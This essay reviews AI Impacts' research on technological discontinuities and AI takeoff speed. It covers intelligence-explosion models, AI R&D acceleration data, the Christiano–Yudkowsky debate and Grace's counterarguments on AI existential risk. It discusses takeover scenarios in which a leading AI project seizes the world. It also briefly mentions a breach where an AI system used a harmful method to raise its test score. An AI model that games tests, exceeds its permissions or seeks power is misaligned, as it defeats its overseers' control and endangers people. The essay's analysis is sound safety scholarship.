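Intelligence may be simple, since evolution found human intelligence fairly quickly and the thinking needed to play Go might be most of what many other intellectual tasks require. If so, researchers might find the key to it in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence proved exceptionally simple and very simple inventions proved to cause jumps.

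In another version of the argument, deep learning is already the key discovery, and the remaining work is mostly hardware and adjustment. That would normally lead to continuous progress, and it fits recent history better. The biggest recent change in method was probably the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to these models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. An important idea seems to have sped up progress without causing a ten-year leap. But this is only one example, and a future discovery could still be different.

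### Copies

The first AGI would take enormous effort to develop but very little to copy, so the world could go from one AGI to millions almost immediately. AI Impacts points out that the same is true of all software. A better audio player can spread to many machines, but on each it replaces a slightly worse one. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but AI Impacts couldn't see how it would cause one.

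The train-versus-test argument is another reason to expect many copies. Searching for an AGI design probably takes much more computing power than training one system, which takes much more than running it. Whoever finds a design will therefore have enough hardware to run many copies. AI Impacts gives the same reply, but is less sure it has understood the best version of this argument.

The possible number of copies is large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level system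 would cost no more to run than current ones.

But OpenAI is already making use of its computers before the first AGI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for each day of human work by mid-August. Like the audio player, a better model will mostly replace slightly worse ones. This supports AI Impacts' reply if the slightly worse models can do nearly the same job, but they may not be able to if they still need a person's help.

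### First versions

The starting-high argument is that a jump could come at the first step up from zero, which AI Impacts leaves out of its base rate. The first airplane was already about 40 feet wide, and AGI might similarly start at a high level on some new measure that matters a great deal. AI Impacts replies that if the new ability matters, people have probably been pursuing the same end by other means. A trait that transformed the economy would also affect an existing measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that measure would have to jump as well.

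Part of the argument was that AGI might not come in useful but low-quality versions. Language models are good evidence against this, because people found uses for the weaker models as well as the stronger ones. According to Understanding AI, METR's tests found that GPT-3.5 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take 4 minutes, o1 40 minutes and GPT-5 3 hours.

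The uneven-skills argument is that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, and by then it will probably be far better than a person at some parts. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be superb at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet jumps are rare. It adds that people can use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers do with computer navigation. It concedes that some strengths can't be used early. A computer's speed, for example, is of little use to a car that still needs a human to steer it.

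AI's skills have been very uneven. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, while Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems. As AI Impacts expected, companies have used AI alongside their staff for the tasks it does well.

The argument from precedent is that AlphaZero was a jump, but this claim has not been investigated. AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had been working to improve. The 2026 result on matrix multiplication comes close to meeting this condition, but the jump was in mathematics rather than in a measure of AI.

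### If jumps are less rare

In several of these replies, AI Impacts argues that other technologies would jump often if simplicity, copying or uneven skills caused jumps, and that they don't. This argument depends on jumps being uncommon, but AI Impacts did not rewrite the replies after Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought.

How much the special arguments matter depends on the default chance of a large jump to human-level AI. Suppose, as an illustration that is not the project's own, that together they double the odds of such a jump. If the default chance is 1%, they raise it to only about 2%, so accepting them changes little. If it is 14%, the share of past progress that came in large, robust jumps in the historical sample, they raise it to about 25%. The sample favored trends with jumps, so 14% is probably too high. But arguments that are only slightly persuasive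 deserve more attention when the default chance isn't negligible.

AI Impacts says that even if jumps in value were common, the argument from payoff thresholds would be only slightly stronger, because it gives no reason to think AGI is especially prone to such jumps.

### Payoff thresholds

A boat that gets steadily better will one day be good enough to reach the next island. Gradual progress in AI could likewise suddenly change its economic value or its ability to take over the world.

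AI Impacts answers with an example about guns. Suppose current guns fire bullets at 100 meters per second, and a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 meters per second, but other increases in speed help only slightly. Manufacturers could sell the faster gun for a hundred times as much, so they will try to build it as soon as they can do so for slightly less than a hundred times the usual cost. When they succeed, the speed of guns jumps, but value for money hardly changes because buyers pay nearly a hundred times the price for a gun that is a hundred times as useful. Value for money then improves gradually as the gun gets cheaper to make.

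An expected gain attracts effort until the cost of that effort uses up most of it. AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and was unsure how well the evidence supports it. The atomic bomb fits this argument, since it was a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not obviously in energy per dollar. None of the three measures of value in the later historical study jumped, though three is a small sample.

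However, this reply holds only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and can reach it early by spending more. Otherwise, the technology will reach the threshold cheaply and its value will jump. AI Impacts also wrote that it knew of few large jumps even in technical measures. Its research later found several that occurred when a technology gained the range to cross the Atlantic, which is a larger version of the boat example.

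More importantly, the reply applies only to abilities that people are trying to buy. AI developers work toward profitable abilities, so investment should make progress toward those gradual. But nobody is paying for small improvements in an AI system's ability to seize power. A company pursuing something else could accidentally build a system with that ability, and no earlier spending would have made the change gradual. Value for money is also the wrong measure of danger. The first atomic bombs may not have been good value, but they allowed a single plane to destroy a city.

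For economic value, the evidence so far fits the reply. Chan and colleagues observe that AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined, so expected gains are attracting effort. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But a year at the 2026 rate would put revenue only about four months ahead of the 2025 trend.

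### Competition with humans

The argument from payoff thresholds requires a reason to expect such a threshold for AI in particular, and competition with human workers might be one. An AI worker slightly worse than a person may be worth little when people are available, while one slightly better could replace them everywhere. Technologies also rarely overtake something as common and important as human labor.

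AI Impacts replies that people differ greatly in skill, so there is no single human level to pass, and that AI will overtake people at some tasks long before others. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human skill proved very narrow on some ability that matters for almost every task.

AI took decades to cross that range in chess and Go, but it has been much quicker on some tasks that matter for AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude rewrites the training code for a small model to make it run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. Eleven months later, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

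Judgment has improved more slowly. Anthropic asked Claude what to do at 129 moments when its researchers had chosen an unproductive next step, then had another copy of Claude compare its answers with the researchers' choices with the benefit of hindsight. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64%. Because the moments were selected for human mistakes, the results don't show that Claude's judgment is better in general.

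AI Impacts' reply treats tasks separately, but most jobs combine many tasks that depend on one another. Suppose AI does its part of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Then:

maximum speedup = 1 / share of the work that still needs people

| Share that needs people | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |
| None | No limit from people |

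If AI takes over tasks at a steady rate, nearly all of the speedup comes at the end. This is probably the best version of the argument, because it holds even if people vary in skill and AI overtakes them one task at a time. It also explains how copying could still matter. If millions of agents each need a supervisor, the number of supervisors limits how much they can do, and that limit disappears when they no longer need one.

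OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what its researchers ask agents to do, and more than half of the agents' successes on four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Research also needs experiments, computing power and training runs that can take three months or more, which would prevent an unlimited speedup even if no work were left for people.

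### Models of AI improving AI

Discussion of the intelligence explosion has changed more since 2018 than discussion of the other arguments. The argument is that human brains are the main source of intelligence and haven't been able to improve themselves much, whereas AI systems can help build better AI systems. AI Impacts notes that an intelligence explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but it could look like one from outside.

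AI Impacts countered that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It said the feedback-loop argument could become strong if someone found a good reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if quantitative models based on current data suggested very fast growth.

Such models now exist. Chan and colleagues use a standard one from the economics of innovation:

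rate of software improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software amounts to more research effort. Progress then accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

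Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That would be a historic event, but a small jump on AI Impacts' scale. Nine doublings at the current rate would take about 40 months, so completing them in 17 would put the software about two years ahead of trend. In the model, the lead would pass ten years less than two months later, and the software would become infinitely good in about the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down in the limit, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Nobody knows how long r would stay above 1, so it is unclear whether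 the loop would produce a lead of two years or ten.

The estimates of r are also weak. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so hardware may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes the evidence as inconclusive but the possibility as serious enough to prepare for.

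Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. In their model, it is if:

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the first term at 1, because algorithms had been improving about threefold a year while research effort also roughly tripled. They set the last at 6.5. With these values, each new point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort by at least 15%. They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that comes to 9% a point, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

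So the loop seems too weak at present, but the margin may be smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which, if correct, would lower the threshold to about 7% with nothing else changed. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones did.

Even a loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only briefly. If two steps in training use equal resources and AI can speed up just one of them, perfecting that step makes the whole process only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also think progress could accelerate in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, without accelerating much in the rest of the economy.

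Computing power may be the most important bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether AI companies can make up for a shortage of it with more research labor. They can in the basic model, but in a second model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, they can't and the feedback loop stalls. The available data don't show which model is right.

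*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI progress with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. Improvements build on themselves when the number is above 1. If companies learn from one another, it can be above 1 for the whole field even when it is below 1 for each company on its own, so looking at a single company may miss this.

AI Impacts' second condition is therefore partly met. Models of full automation suggest very fast growth, but the best attempt to estimate the feedback loop from current data puts it below the threshold. Now that there are specific estimates, it is no longer enough to answer that feedback loops rarely dominate.

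### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

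These figures measure activity, and it is hard to tell how much faster the research itself is going. The fourfold gain in productivity comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic employees, and people are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) had dismissed an earlier Anthropic survey as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate of the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic of only about 1.6 times.

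Experts also disagree about what a given speedup would achieve. Anthropic thought that doubling its overall pace would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speedup in labor would be enough.

The most direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, as METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, did in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). For all developers together, the speedup was 1.4 times.

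METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate is the weakest part of the finding, because progress also sped up in 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

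Anthropic seems to have been unsure how large the speedup from AI was. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in August the company publicly put it at less than a factor of two, but conceded in the private version of the same report that it might be higher.

Forecasters had considered a larger acceleration unlikely. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 people with excellent forecasting records how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast for two years before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the other forecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the other forecasters' rose to 18%. With so few participants, these numbers are only suggestive.

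If Anthropic kept improving its models at a constant 1.9 times the old pace, it would take about 11 years to get ten years ahead of its earlier trend. The acceleration so far is therefore far too small to count as a jump by AI Impacts' definition. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising, and one year of faster progress is too short to show whether it will.

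## How the findings were used in the dispute over takeoff speed

Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded its host MIRI, have disagreed for years about how AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects the change to start gradually, while Yudkowsky expects it to start suddenly. They argued partly about whether AI Impacts' record of past technologies, including ships, bridges and explosives, is relevant to the question.

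### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform economic growth and military power.

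Paul Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

AI Impacts' formula can be used to estimate the size of the jump Christiano was betting against, though this calculation is only an illustration. If output doubled in one year straight from today's pace, it would gain 25 years of growth in that year, putting it 24 years ahead of trend. Even this sudden takeoff, which Christiano considers unlikely, could therefore be a moderate jump in output, far short of the hundred-year jumps behind AI Impacts' main base rates. In his "slow" takeoff, a four-year doubling comes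 first, with growth nearly seven times as fast as today's, and the one-year doubling would then be only three years ahead of the new trend.

Christiano published the essay in February 2018, two years before Grace reported the main historical results. Alexander notes that Christiano named no specific technologies and refers readers to Grace's examples.

In later discussions Christiano said he would infer from such a record that jumps will be rare where many people are already working hard on a problem, because they will have found most of the easy gains. He thought a group could still leap ahead if it was large compared with all the earlier effort, as DeepMind's team was when it took on Go programs written by one or two people. He put that jump at a few years. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before AGI, which would leave little room for a newcomer to do the same.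 Even so, according to Alexander, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on the gradual side, used AI Impacts' work more directly, citing its pages on how long AI took to cross the range of human performance as evidence that progress would be smoother than the evolution of modern humans. He expected AI to speed up its own development enormously. But he thought an unprecedented leap in algorithms at exactly that moment would be a separate coincidence, and that anyone predicting both should lower their probability accordingly.

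### Why Yudkowsky thought bridges were irrelevant

Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at an ordinary pace until an AI system crosses some threshold and kills everyone. He thinks weaker AI may well exist before then but will have little effect on output, because regulators and bureaucracies will keep it out of most industries. His favorite precedent is human evolution, in which a modest change to an ape's brain led to spaceships.

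According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the 2018 essay together on September 14 and 15, 2021. When asked, Yudkowsky said he would infer essentially nothing from a low base rate of jumps. He said he discussed ship sizes only to try to understand why Christiano and Shulman found them relevant.

His colleague Rob Bensinger stated the objection most clearly. Suppose there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person on modest hardware. Whether it exists is a fact about computing, and there is no obvious reason why a world that contains it should also have more jumps in bridge spans. In terms of probability:

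new odds = old odds × (chance of this record if the algorithm exists / chance of this record if it doesn't)

If the two chances are equal, the record of bridges and ships leaves the odds where they were.

The gradual side suggested two reasons why the chances might differ. Clever ideas may achieve more in some worlds, which would produce big breakthroughs in many fields, including AI. Intense competition among innovators may also smooth progress in any field where it occurs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who shared much of Christiano's view, read the study as a measure of how often one innovation greatly improves something that people already spend heavily to improve. She added that the study doesn't depend on AI being like a bridge.

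That is a reasonable defense of using the record as a starting point, but a weaker defense of the final estimate, because many of the 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest man-made object, measure things that few people were trying to improve. Bensinger accepted that a technology picked at random would probably have little impact, but thought this was of little use once he knew that the technology was AI.

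Some of what Yudkowsky expects also falls outside the study. One of his examples is the Wright brothers' plane, whose prototypes could not fly at all, let alone 80% as well as the final version. AI Impacts excludes such first steps from zero, so its base rates don't cover them. Cotra replied that the first flight had little immediate effect on travel. The transatlantic record supports her, since planes did not affect it until sixteen years later, but they then beat it by a wide margin.

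### How the choice of comparison decides the answer

More broadly, Yudkowsky complained that people can get any answer they like by choosing what to compare AI with. He imagined someone at the start of the human lineage using the heights at which various species fly to calculate whether any species would ever leave the atmosphere. Alexander calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis" and thinks neither man entirely avoided it. AI Impacts or others have examined several of the examples he lists for each side.

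| Example | Who used it | What the measurements show |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yudkowsky | A jump of about 7,000 years in energy per kilogram, but no clear jump in energy per dollar |
| AlphaGo | Yudkowsky | Perhaps a few years ahead, partly because of hardware |
| Chess programs | Christiano | No departure of more than about five years |
| Ships | Christiano | One ship about 400 years ahead in tonnage on the usual trend |

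Ships are a poor example of smooth progress, and AlphaGo was a less dramatic leap than its reputation suggests, so the data don't simply favor the side that cited them. Measurements can correct these examples without showing which of them AI most resembles.

Soon after Grace published her own arguments in 2018, Yudkowsky distinguished arguments that use past technology as evidence about how effort turns into results from those that just put AI in a class and require strong proof from anyone who says it is different. He found it hard to tell which arguments were of which kind, though he also said her piece had raised the level of the debate.

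Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thought the word "discontinuity" was part of the problem. He was less concerned with leaps during one system's training than with new designs that improve much more steeply than existing ones. Grace replied that she usually meant one system doing much better than the system before it, and that a leap in training mattered only if it led to that. A new design that quickly passed everything before it would also be a jump in her sense, so their positions were closer than their wording made them seem.

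### Fast progress without a break in trend

In 2020 Sammy Martin argued that many people had confused a fast takeoff with a discontinuous one. World output over the past 10,000 years roughly follows a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. AI progress could continue a curve like that and become extremely fast without departing from the trend. Martin counted progress as discontinuous only if it switched to a new mode of growth, through a sudden step either in AI's abilities or in how quickly they improve. This is broader than AI Impacts' definition, which requires a single advance far above the trend.

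Martin thought that people on both sides mostly agreed that once AI could do everything a person can, it would help build better AI and progress would be very fast. But this doesn't show how progress gets to that point. If weaker AI already helps a little with research, the pace will rise steadily beforehand, and human-level AI will arrive sooner. A sudden jump in progress requires some threshold below which AI can hardly improve itself.

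Yudkowsky believes there is a threshold, and compares it to the point at which a nuclear reaction sustains itself, where a very small change in the material makes an enormous difference to the outcome. If each fission causes 1.001 more on average, one fission becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. If each causes only 0.999 more, the average after 10,000 generations is about 0.00005, so the reaction has almost certainly died out.

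Christiano answered that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If people take a year to double AI's abilities, AI will take over the work when it can also do this in about a year, long before it can do it in ten seconds. Later doublings might take six months, then three. If the time kept halving, the whole series would add up to two years:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

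This is continuous, but it would leave governments very little time to act. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff is similar. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman.

Martin read AI Impacts' results as confirming that jumps usually happen where physics makes them unavoidable. He contrasted nuclear weapons with guns, which many people improved in small steps, and with aircraft, which few people were working on. The results only partly support this, because the Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* probably owed at least as much to what people wanted, or were willing to pay for, as to physics.

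He also explained why continuity matters for safety even when takeoff is fast. Some plans for keeping AI under control rely on weaker systems to supervise slightly stronger ones. That could work in a fast takeoff made of many small steps, but it would probably fail if one system were much stronger than the one before it.

Another writer distinguished between a break in trend, a high rate of progress, and a takeoff that takes little calendar time. A sudden jump might at least alarm people, whereas slow, steady progress could let them get used to each change until it was too late to respond. A single project could also get too far ahead for others to catch up without any break in trend, if takeoff were short enough for it to keep its work secret throughout.

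### Why a small lead might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former contributor to AI Impacts, had described that last possibility in 2019. In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries but keep learning from everyone else's. The best project starts a year ahead of the next. Spying and leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then six months bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years did during the Industrial Revolution. The leader might then be able to take over the world, even though no measure of AI has departed from its trend.

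AI Impacts studied jumps partly because it seemed that one party could gain a decisive advantage only through a large jump. If Kokotajlo is right, that danger would remain even if jumps were very rare, so the historical work would be less reassuring.

His argument depends on the lead shrinking more slowly than progress speeds up. If a rival can steal or copy a new system within days, the two will stay close together even when progress is very fast. Christiano also thinks someone would already have made a fortune from a slightly weaker system, so the leader would have well-funded competitors. Yudkowsky doubts that markets work so well. He argued that important inventions often come from areas where few people were investing, as AlphaGo did, and that the chipmaker TSMC has kept a lead in an industry where rivals spend billions.

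### How people remembered the findings

About two years after Grace published the results, a reader reviewing them admitted remembering that jumps "barely happen at all", with nuclear weapons as a questionable exception. On rereading the post, the reviewer was surprised by how many jumps it described. The study never claimed that jumps were so rare, and nearly a third of its trends had at least one large, robust jump.

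*Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, also simplifies the finding, though less badly. It distinguishes speed from continuity, then states that technological discontinuities "have historically been rare" and that some researchers cite this in favor of a continuous takeoff. The claim of rarity is fair for any given year, but it leaves out the fact that 14% of all progress in AI Impacts' sample came in large, robust jumps.

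The reviewer also thought that studying past trends had already contributed most of what it could to forecasting AI. A specialist in the subject disagreed, saying that hardly anyone had looked at such trends, inside or outside universities.

### Where the disputants stand in 2026

Christiano now works at Anthropic and is much more alarmed than before. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This doesn't mean he now expects a sudden takeoff. He always expected the later stages to be very fast, and people could lose control of AI even if it had improved smoothly.

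Kokotajlo's views also seem to have changed little on this point. *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, describes AI that speeds up AI research in stages and becomes vastly superhuman within a couple of years. The takeoff is fast but has no single large unexplained leap, and the leading company's small advantage matters a great deal.

It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky has revised his view, because he has always been more confident about how AI development ends than about how it gets there. But in 2021 he and Christiano tried to find earlier events that they would predict differently, and some of these have now happened.

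In one forecast, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first said less than 4% and later moved to about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's revised one by a factor of about two.

Another was a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI caused rapid economic growth, meaning a sustained 7% a year. Christiano put the chance of this at about one in three. Yudkowsky thought such a proof would fit his picture better than Christiano's, but put the chance of one appearing before the world ended at only 40 to 65%. Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer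 checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. There has been no such growth in the world economy. By Alpöge's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so it is debatable whether the proof was fully automated. Even if it was, it favors Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a factor of two at most. Both results are in mathematics, so they aren't independent tests.

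Other developments look more like Christiano's predictions. He expected poor coding assistants to become slightly better ones, and eventually to speed up programming a great deal before anything catastrophic happened. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if coding assistants either stagnated for five years or leaped ahead in two. He also said he would feel a little more as if he were living in Christiano's world once companies were investing more than $50 billion in a single model, and that trillions of dollars in AI revenue would nearly contradict his own view. Neither has clearly happened yet, but spending and revenue have been rising quickly.

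Christiano's main prediction is still open, since world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one. One critic has offered to bet against it at two to one, arguing that AI is improving much faster than it is producing economic value. If the critic wins, Christiano will have been wrong about the economy but could still be right that AI itself improved without a sudden jump, because regulation and slow adoption can hold back output while the technology advances.

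## Gaps in the basic case for existential risk from AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would become dangerous, but agreed that it could. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) wrote down the usual argument for existential risk from AI, as she knew it from many conversations, then listed the gaps she saw in it. AI Impacts (2022) counted sixteen when it posted the list on its blog.

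The argument is about AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable person, and it has three steps:

1. Such systems will probably pursue goals. Companies will pay for systems that do, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent goals has a reason to make them more consistent.
2. Those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down human goals or how to give an AI system any particular goal reliably, and most goals give a system a reason to seek control.
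3. Systems with bad goals will then determine the future. One of them might destroy humanity quickly, or many might gradually gain power because they are more intelligent than people.

For most of the gaps, Grace also described what the world might look like if the gap mattered. She thought someone could probably fill some of the gaps, and she didn't mean them as refutations. She had not yet reviewed what others had written. She concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she couldn't see how anyone came to think it overwhelmingly likely.

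MIRI, which houses AI Impacts, is much more pessimistic. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists think smarter-than-human AI will result in an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein wrote the most detailed reply to Grace. They think AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe eventually unless alignment research makes big advances. They also think most of the gaps she describes disappear if the argument for existential risk is stated slightly differently.

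### Whether AI systems will pursue goals in a dangerous way

Grace's first objection is that "goal-directed" can mean several things. The most dangerous kind of goal-directedness is utility maximization, which means always doing whatever best satisfies one fixed ranking of outcomes. A utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will fight over the energy.

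No real system can maximize perfectly, because the calculations are too hard. Grace imagines a range from an ordinary thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Useful AI might stay well short of that extreme. A household robot could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and tidy reliably without looking for new ways to tidy or trying to become more consistent.

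She also expects customers to prefer such systems. If maximizers do terrible things whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, they will also cause many smaller problems, and people will avoid buying them. In the world she imagines, an AI system that works for Walmart makes plans and forecasts as a person in that job would. It doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way. A later version of the argument, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, adds the example of a horse, which has weak goals of its own and is plausibly worth more than one that zealously optimized for something.

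Jenner and Treutlein answer that the argument doesn't depend on utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, and say that the danger depends on how hard the objective is. Driving a car across town is a safe enough objective. But a system that achieves something humanity currently can't must find a new way to do it, and many new ways involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. Once one party uses a powerful AI system to place its election ads, the other party needs a system that can beat it.

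This reply shows that an AI system could be dangerous without being a perfect maximizer. It is less convincing about how often new methods will be harmful. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and Claude helped find a proof without seizing anything. However, a proof needs only reasoning, while preventing all disease requires action in the world. The Hugging Face breach is an example of a harmful method, which an AI system used only to get a better test score.

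Grace's other objection to this step is that nobody has measured the pressures toward goal-directedness, which might be too weak to matter. In the scenario she imagines, people mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and companies that want to avoid building agents can easily do so.

The economic part of this objection now looks weak. OpenAI's heavy use of AI agents in its own research shows strong demand for systems that can finish long tasks, although customers who want a task finished don't necessarily want a maximizer.

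There is less evidence about whether AI systems will make themselves more consistent. Grace gives an example of how the attempt could fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If the system tries to fix this circle by valuing oranges and pears equally, it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are no more consistent than before.

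*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that a system able to modify itself quickly would take many such steps and stop only when it saw nothing left to fix. If it were much smarter than people, they would then see no inconsistency in it either. This is plausible if AI improves mainly by rewriting itself. If AI systems of many kinds build and sell one another's successors, buyers' preferences for reliable products may matter more, as the essay accepts.

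In 2022 Grace stated the first step of the argument as a claim about any given superhuman system. The AI Impacts version, which she last edited in September 2024, claims only that at least some of these systems will have goals. This is much easier to defend, but if most systems are harmless, the argument also has to explain why they couldn't help people restrain the few dangerous ones.

Some people reject the first step simply because they think machines don't want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used this as his main argument in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now counts it among the objections that first occur to people and already have well-known answers. Jenner and Treutlein's definition is one such answer, since it refers only to what a system does, not whether it feels anything.

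### Whether the goals will be bad enough

People already differ in their values, and would probably still differ after long reflection. Grace infers that human values cover a region rather than a single point, and that an AI system with values inside that region would produce a future no worse than one in which somebody else's values prevailed. A wider region contains values that are tolerable as long as society provides the right incentives, which is how it manages most people who are unusually bad. Expecting disaster therefore requires showing that developers can't align AI closely enough, not just that they can't align it perfectly.

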